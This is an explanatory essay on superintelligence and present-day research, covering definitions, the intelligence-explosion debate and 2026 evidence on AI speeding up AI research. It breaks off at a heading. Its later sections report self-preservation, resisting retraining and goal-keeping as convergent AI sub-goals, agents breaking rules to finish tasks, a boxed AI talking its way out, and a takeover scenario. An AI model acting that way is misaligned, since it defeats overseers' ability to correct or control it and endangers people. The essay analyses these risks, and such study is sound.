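# Superintelligent AI and its relevance to present-day research

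## What is superintelligence, and what is the dispute about?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and many later writers on AI have adopted the same definition or a similar one. Nobody has built such a system yet, but AI researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much the prospect of one should shape their work today. Some think a superintelligent machine would be so difficult to control that research on the problem has to begin long before the machine exists. Others think the prospect is too distant or too speculative to justify taking attention away from the harms that AI systems already cause.

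### What the word covers

The definition requires a superintelligence to outperform people by a large margin and across a very wide range of subjects. A chess program that can beat every human player meets only the first condition, because it can do nothing else. For that reason, AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* singles out "virtually all domains" as the important part of the wording. In his late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom required a superintelligence to be much cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom and social ability as well as creativity in science. A machine that proved theorems at great speed but gave people poor advice about their lives would not qualify.

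Bostrom's definition does not make clear how many gaps "virtually all" allows. An AI system might surpass experts in mathematics and programming but do badly at tasks that an office worker finds routine. Critics of the book have also pointed out that he defines superintelligence by performance without defining intelligence itself. The definition applies to any intellect, whatever it is made of. AISafety.info notes that a human with enough technological enhancement would count, although writers nearly always have AI in mind.

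Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold than superintelligence. The term usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks them about a related milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could narrowly meet any of these definitions and still fall well short of superintelligence.

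### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

One of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His example, quoted in the reader's notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain on a computer. Running ten thousand times faster than the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would see the outside world as almost motionless and could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

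A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Existing systems include companies, governments and academic disciplines, which are already collective intelligences of a sort. A hypothetical example is a million copies of an AI system, each about as good as one capable human researcher, that divide a research programme among themselves and pool the results. Such a collective improves when it gains members or when its members organise themselves better.

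Collective superintelligence does best on work that splits into parallel parts. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching the internet for a single fact. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A participant in the group's discussion argued that adding scientists had achieved almost nothing. By his own unpublished count, drawn from four lists of important advances, the number of advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since a field has limited attention for new papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first, Nobel-winning experiments were fairly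 simple, while a publishable result a few years later required stacking several flawless layers. Another participant admitted that he knew of no evidence that would decide between the explanations. If poor organisation caused the decline, a collective of AI systems might avoid it by organising better, but if the easy discoveries are gone, even a well-run collective would face the same problem.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with animals. A quality superintelligence would be to people roughly what people are to dogs. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this comparison in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom's book. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of such a life would add up to any human insight. He called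 merely faster thinking "weak superhumanity" and the difference in quality "strong superhumanity". He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, although he thought the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

The forms suit different tasks, but Bostrom argues that each could eventually produce the others. A very fast mind, for instance, would have time to design a qualitatively better one.

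### How the idea reached the AI companies

People have speculated about machines that surpass their makers for about as long as computers have existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

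The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that it could therefore design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He expected this to require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory as a step towards that understanding.

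Vinge took up Good's argument in 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought Good had understood the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting human affairs would fail, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw AI as only one of several routes to it. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

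In his late-1990s paper, Bostrom argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In his 2014 book, he gave no date but argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and might take over the world to achieve whatever goals it had. Little of this was new, and a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, described his contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a disorderly body of ideas from the edges of academic life. The book reached readers far outside philosophy, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Altman wrote in 2015 that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, and he helped to found OpenAI the same year.

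Within a decade companies had made superintelligence an explicit goal. In 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published proposals for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within about ten years. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only declared purpose is to build a superintelligence that is safe by design. Investors valued it at $30 billion in February 2025, when it had no product. Later that year Meta named its new AI division, led by Alexandr Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A researcher who ignores superintelligence in 2026 is therefore ignoring something that large companies openly say they want to make, whether or not they can.

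### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

The term now has a second meaning in the US federal government. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order changes the name but not the legal scope. It uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Programs that recommend films or play chess fit this definition.

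Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

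Others have not adopted the executive order's term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and that Representative Ted Lieu expected Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near the high standard the term normally implies. Even federal departments use both names on their websites. The choice of definition can change what a political demand means. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which would prohibit a kind of system that does not yet exist if the word is used in Bostrom's sense, but every AI system in the country if it is used in the order's sense. Spelling is a rough guide to which sense is meant, since the AI industry usually writes one word in lower case and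 the order uses two words with capitals.

### Five separate claims

People who argue about whether superintelligence matters to present-day research are often arguing about different things. The case for giving it a large place in research joins together at least five claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It may come soon.
3. It would be dangerous.
4. Researchers can do useful work on the danger now.
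5. That work deserves priority over other work, including work on the harms of existing AI.

Some of these claims depend on one another. Superintelligence can't come soon if it is impossible, and research on it deserves no priority if it would be useless. Otherwise the claims are largely independent, and different evidence bears on each. Whether superintelligence is possible is a question about minds and machines, while its timing depends on the pace of engineering. The claim about danger concerns what a superintelligence would do if someone built one, so a person can believe it while expecting superintelligence to be centuries away. Whether useful work can start today depends on how much anyone can learn about a system before it exists. Deciding its priority requires a comparison with everything else that the same researchers and money could do, and two people who agree on all the facts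 might still weigh present and future harms differently. The familiar labels "near-term" and "long-term" research cover only the question of timing.

Vinge describes a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer maker, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Participants generally agreed that minds could exist on something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed enormously about how much computing power the hardware would need. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never happen if the more pessimistic minority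 was right, or if Roger Penrose and John Searle were right in their well-known arguments against machine minds being possible at all.

Good, Vinge and Bostrom each accepted a different set of the claims. Good believed that an ultraintelligent machine was possible and would probably come within decades, and he favoured building one. He wrote that "the survival of man" depended on building one early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He did see a problem of control, but he treated it as a proviso in his famous passage. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

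Vinge agreed about possibility and timing, thought the danger extreme, and doubted that the obvious remedies would work. He argued that laws against building such machines would merely ensure that someone else built them first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He thought locking the machine away would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoners' time, they would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to their release. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge still thought people could influence the conditions under which the change began, and he recommended research on combining human and computer abilities.

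In 2014 Bostrom left open whether human-level AI would arrive within years, later in the century or not for centuries, but he argued that the problem of control was hard enough to deserve serious work in the meantime. Rejecting every near-term forecast of superintelligence therefore does not answer his argument. A critic would have to argue that the danger is unreal, that work done so far in advance would be wasted, or that other problems deserve the effort more.

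Believing that superintelligence is dangerous does not determine what a person does about it either. Wang leads Meta's work on AI, and the division he was hired to run has superintelligence in its name. In late 2026, he warned that superintelligence is coming soon. Giella reported that he finds it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, and that he urged leaders not to hand society over to AI.

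## Could AI far surpass people, and how fast?

### Does intelligence come in amounts?

The claim that superintelligence is possible assumes that intelligence is a quantity, and that one mind can have far more of it than another. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this is a mistake. In an interview with Quillette (2018), he called general AI "probably an incoherent concept", which people had reached by stretching the differences between individual humans too far. He made the case again in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), arguing that writers who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power and draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to omniscience. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can know about the world only what observation and experiment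 have revealed. He held to this view in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026). A satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), gave him a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir.

Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Pinker in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He starts from the observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be more intelligent again and at some point to surpass people, and he says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He also offers evidence that "intelligence" refers to something real. People who do well at one intellectual task tend to do well at others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and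 birds. Successive AI models fit the pattern too. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

Part of the exchange concerned Pinker's record of predicting AI progress. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 solved the problem easily.

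Correlations between abilities justify a rough ranking of minds, but they don't supply a unit of intelligence, so nobody can say what "twice as intelligent" means. A ranking that runs from mice to GPT-6 also doesn't show how much further the ranking extends. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, and objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities.

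Bostrom's definition does not need a unit, though. It requires only that a system far outperform people in one domain after another. A system built from a thousand separate mechanisms, each much better than human experts at its own job, would qualify. Pinker's point about mechanisms might then correctly describe how a superintelligence works without ruling one out. His point about knowledge is harder to set aside. A machine that reasons flawlessly about a new drug still has to wait for the trial, and similar waits limit how fast it can pull ahead in any field where gathering facts takes a long time.

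### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also find superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do on a task from its power to change the world. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors of fifty thousand years ago, but tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge give them vastly more control over their surroundings. On this view, AI is another tool people can use, so we learn little about who will be in charge by comparing an AI system with an unaided human brain. Kapoor added on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a very capable system gets real-world power only through human and institutional choices.

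Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people in some fields. It can at chess, but it may not be able to at predicting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can predict them. They therefore forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The distinction between capability and power weakens the argument that a machine cleverer than us would rule us, but it does less to show that capability will grow slowly. AI research takes place on AI companies' own computers, and those companies are keen to hand the work over to AI systems. A system could become very good at improving AI before anyone outside those companies had decided to give it power over anything else.

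### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good's reason for expecting an intelligence explosion has three steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are.
2. The machine is itself the best that people have managed to design, so it could design something better than itself.
3. Each new machine would in turn be a better designer than the last, and the process would repeat until it left human intelligence far behind.

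Machines that can design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the last step of his argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes to find. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, the second five, and so on, halving each time, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than twenty points in total. Or the gains might stay large while each one takes ten times as much work as the one before. Whether there is an explosion depends on whether the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problem.

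### A simple model of the race

A few lines of algebra make the race precise. Let *R* be all the AI research that anyone has done so far, and let *A* be AI capability, measured by how fast AI systems do research. Suppose that

A = R^r

where the exponent *r* is the return on research. If *r* is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles capability. If *r* is 2, doubling the research quadruples capability, and if *r* is 0.5 it raises capability by only about 41%. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research themselves, so that *R* grows at the rate *A*.

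Now compare one doubling of *A* with the next. For *A* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling of *A* starts from that larger *R* and has to multiply it by the same factor, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. But the systems now work twice as fast at every stage. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. The factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, and above 1 when *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

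| Return on research (*r*) | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

At *r* = 2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The formula then gives infinite capability, so it must stop being accurate some time before that. At *r* = 0.5 capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Someone who thinks *r* is low can therefore accept that machines will one day far surpass people and still reject the explosion.

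Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold in a more general way. They ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises when the level of the technology rises by 1%. If the answer is more than 1%, progress speeds up without any extra people or computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In the simple model, the figure is 2 − 1/*r*, which exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

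### What the model leaves out, and estimates of *r*

In the model, research needs only researchers. Actual AI research also needs computing power, because testing a new idea means training an AI model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the need for computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Better software alone might produce an explosion if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The limited data available suggest that it could not if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. People already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, but nobody knows how far the method can go.

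Limited data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation could also slow progress. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models have got round this by generating attempts and learning from the ones that succeed, but results in biology are harder to check. A large training run can take three months or more, even if a very capable system planned it. And if AI can do 95% of a research project, people still have to do the rest at human speed. Chan and colleagues found no direct data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest of the work.

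Estimates of *r* come from the history of AI software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared research effort with progress in three subfields and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the dividing line. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

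That timetable depends heavily on the starting speed. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the simple model reaches a tenfold pace in a little over three years at *r* = 1.9 and in more than eight years at *r* = 1.2. To reach it in 18 months, the first doubling must take less than six months at *r* = 1.9 and at most a little over two months at *r* = 1.2.

The estimates of *r* are weak because research staff and computing power grew together, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced the progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts disagree about whether an explosion is likely because their data and models are flawed. Even if *r* can be measured, it may not stay constant. It could be 1.5 for a few years and then fall below 1 once researchers have found the easier improvements. Progress would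 then come in a rapid burst, possibly a very large one, before slowing down.

### Chalmers and Thorstad on whether the loop would last

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful defence of Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He noted that it depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this plausible because small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer with a brain not so different from an average one.

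Chalmers also had an answer to the kind of doubt Pinker raises. His argument requires a capacity that helps a system build successors with more of that capacity, and it requires other abilities we care about to rise along with it. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate for this capacity, but it is less clear whether the other abilities would rise with it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems become very good at improving their scores on AI research benchmarks while getting little better at most economically valuable work. Research would then accelerate inside AI companies, but people outside them might hardly notice.

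David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that such a strong claim about growth needs far better evidence than its defenders have given. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling as it had in the early 1970s.

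The finding is sound, but it supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If accumulated research grew about as fast as yearly effort, *r* for chips was around 5. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while *r* remains well above 1. Chip progress didn't explode, because the chips weren't doing the research. What matters for AI is whether it does the research that improves it, which Bloom's figures don't show.

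Thorstad's second argument is stronger. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have tended to produce roughly steady gains in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, doubling efficiency adds a fixed amount to it instead of doubling it, and progress in the simple model slows down at any value of *r*.

A defender of the explosion can answer that efficiency also increases numbers, since a company that needs half as much computing power to run a model can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. That reply is sound but limited, because it relies on collective superintelligence, which brings problems of organisation. A million researchers who duplicate each other's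 work, or all wait for the same experiment, do not advance a field a million times as fast as one.

### Chollet and Newport on the limits of AI systems

In his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on the situation. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive long on the sea floor. People with very high IQs rarely achieve in proportion to their scores, and Chollet thought their circumstances limited them more than their brains did. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He argued that no single human has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that civilisation as a whole gradually improves itself. His example was science, which by his estimate had continued to advance at a roughly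 steady rate while absorbing exponentially more people and money.

Chollet's picture fits a lone machine in a laboratory, like the one Good imagined, better than it fits the systems of 2026. Companies train these systems on much of what civilisation has written down, give them its software tools, and run them in large numbers, so they start with a good deal of the external intelligence that Chollet thought a machine would lack. His example of science is harder to answer, because science is the longest-running example we have of a system that uses its own results to improve itself, and its progress has not been explosive.

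In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that building one would take many key innovations. He says that making language models, the technology AI companies actually use, bigger "won't be nearly enough". He calls the hope that the models will work out the rest themselves a 1960s trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

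Newport may well be right that scale is not enough, but that is compatible with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would find the missing innovations. Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches to AI among the advances that automated research could produce. Newport's charge that nobody engages with the details soon became outdated, because Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both released papers that month consisting largely of details. The dispute is about whether language models can do not only the routine part of research but also the inventive part, and by the end of 2026 there was evidence about both.

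### Time horizons and famous theorems

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, publishes the best-known measure of their progress. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers time human experts on a large set of tasks, then estimate how likely a model is to complete a task given how long it takes a person. The model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. At a stricter standard, such as 80%, the horizon is shorter.

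In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises posts that treat the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

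Mathematics is the clearest case of AI going beyond what people had managed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In July the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which explained an example that Anthropic's Fable model had helped to find and that refuted a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. An OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, a result Alexander cited against Pinker. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written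 proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis was also proved that month, with the help of AI.

Many able people had worked on these problems for decades, so the claim that AI can only repeat what humans already know is no longer reasonable. But pure mathematics is also the field where Pinker's limit matters least, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A model can make a million attempts in training and learn from every one that works.

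### Work that nobody can check automatically

Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful tests matters particularly for recursive self-improvement, because deciding what to measure is part of AI research.

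The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graders gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble saying which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

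Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Whether AI has passed human ability depends on the kind of work. Where AI still trails people, the gap could close. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and two years earlier AI systems could not have attempted most of Epoch's tasks. For now, models are weakest at choosing problems, designing tests and telling a good idea from a dull one. If those skills prove slow to automate, they will delay the rest of the work.

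### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

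The doubling rests mainly on a single index, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

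Even so, the report surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders missed the acceleration because they see only released models. Based on those alone, one can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. The steeper trend appears when one includes unreleased models.

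Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and greater organisational effort. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

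The companies may differ in how much work they delegate. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. That figure measures something different from DeepMind's 88%, so comparing them can't establish which company is further ahead. DeepMind's figures do show that a lab can automate most of its coding without getting faster overall, at least for a while, evidently because something other than writing code was limiting its speed.

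Acceleration in AI progress sustains itself only if each improvement in the models raises research productivity enough to produce the next improvement sooner. If AI assistance instead doubles researchers' productivity and stays at that level, progress jumps once and then returns to a path set by the difficulty of the problem. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15% higher productivity for each point on Epoch's capabilities index. They estimate, from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

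This is consistent with the estimates that put *r* above 1, because those apply when AI does all the research, not just some of it as in the 9% figure. The return has been rising as models take over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon. That seems the fairest reading of the 2026 evidence, though engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak support for it.

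AI companies hold better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some evidence of this kind at Anthropic, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

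## Would a superintelligent AI pursue its own goals?

If AI systems come to far outperform people, the danger will depend on what they do with their abilities. Most writers who fear superintelligence use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, changing its methods when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish presumably wants nothing, but it has a goal in this sense because it looks for another route to checkmate when an opponent blocks one. Most of these writers don't claim that a superintelligence would be conscious or feel ambition or resentment. An AI system has goals "of its own" if it keeps steering towards an outcome its makers did not intend.

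"Pursuing its own goals" can describe very different cases. A coding agent that breaks a company rule to finish a job has gone against its user's wishes, but only for as long as the job lasts. A system that worked for years towards something nobody had asked for would be far more worrying. The argument about superintelligence is mainly about such lasting goals, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from systems trying too hard to finish a job.

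### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom set out much of the argument in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent could be extremely good at prediction, planning and engineering and use all of these abilities to pursue a goal that seems stupid to us.

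One objection is that a being with a perfect understanding of ethics would see that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and would stop. This is true only if there are moral facts a machine could discover, and if discovering them would change what any intelligent agent pursues. The second condition is doubtful even for people, who often do things they know are wrong. In any case, the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It gives no reason to expect a paperclip maximiser, but it is a reason not to rely on intelligence to prevent one.

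### Means that serve almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents would converge on sub-goals such as self-preservation. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), he reasoned that these sub-goals make an agent more likely to achieve its other goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the sub-goals usually proposed, including acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's current goals. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. It will also prove fewer if someone retrains it to write poetry, so the retraining is a loss by the standard of its current goal.

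Pinker thinks such fears confuse intelligence with motivation. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that this ability does not supply the goal. In his view, people want to dominate each other because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains, and engineers need not build the same drive into a machine.

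Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which also separates intelligence from goals. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes the self-preserving behaviour of AI agents to the pursuit of goals, combined with tools and awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. In the AI 2027 scenario, which Pinker attacks at the start of his November essay, the AI wipes out humanity because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

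Pinker's argument is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligent machines must want power. But it is less reassuring than he suggests, because evolution also gave people sympathy and a sense of fairness. If machines lack ambition because they didn't evolve, they will also lack these traits unless their makers supply them.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

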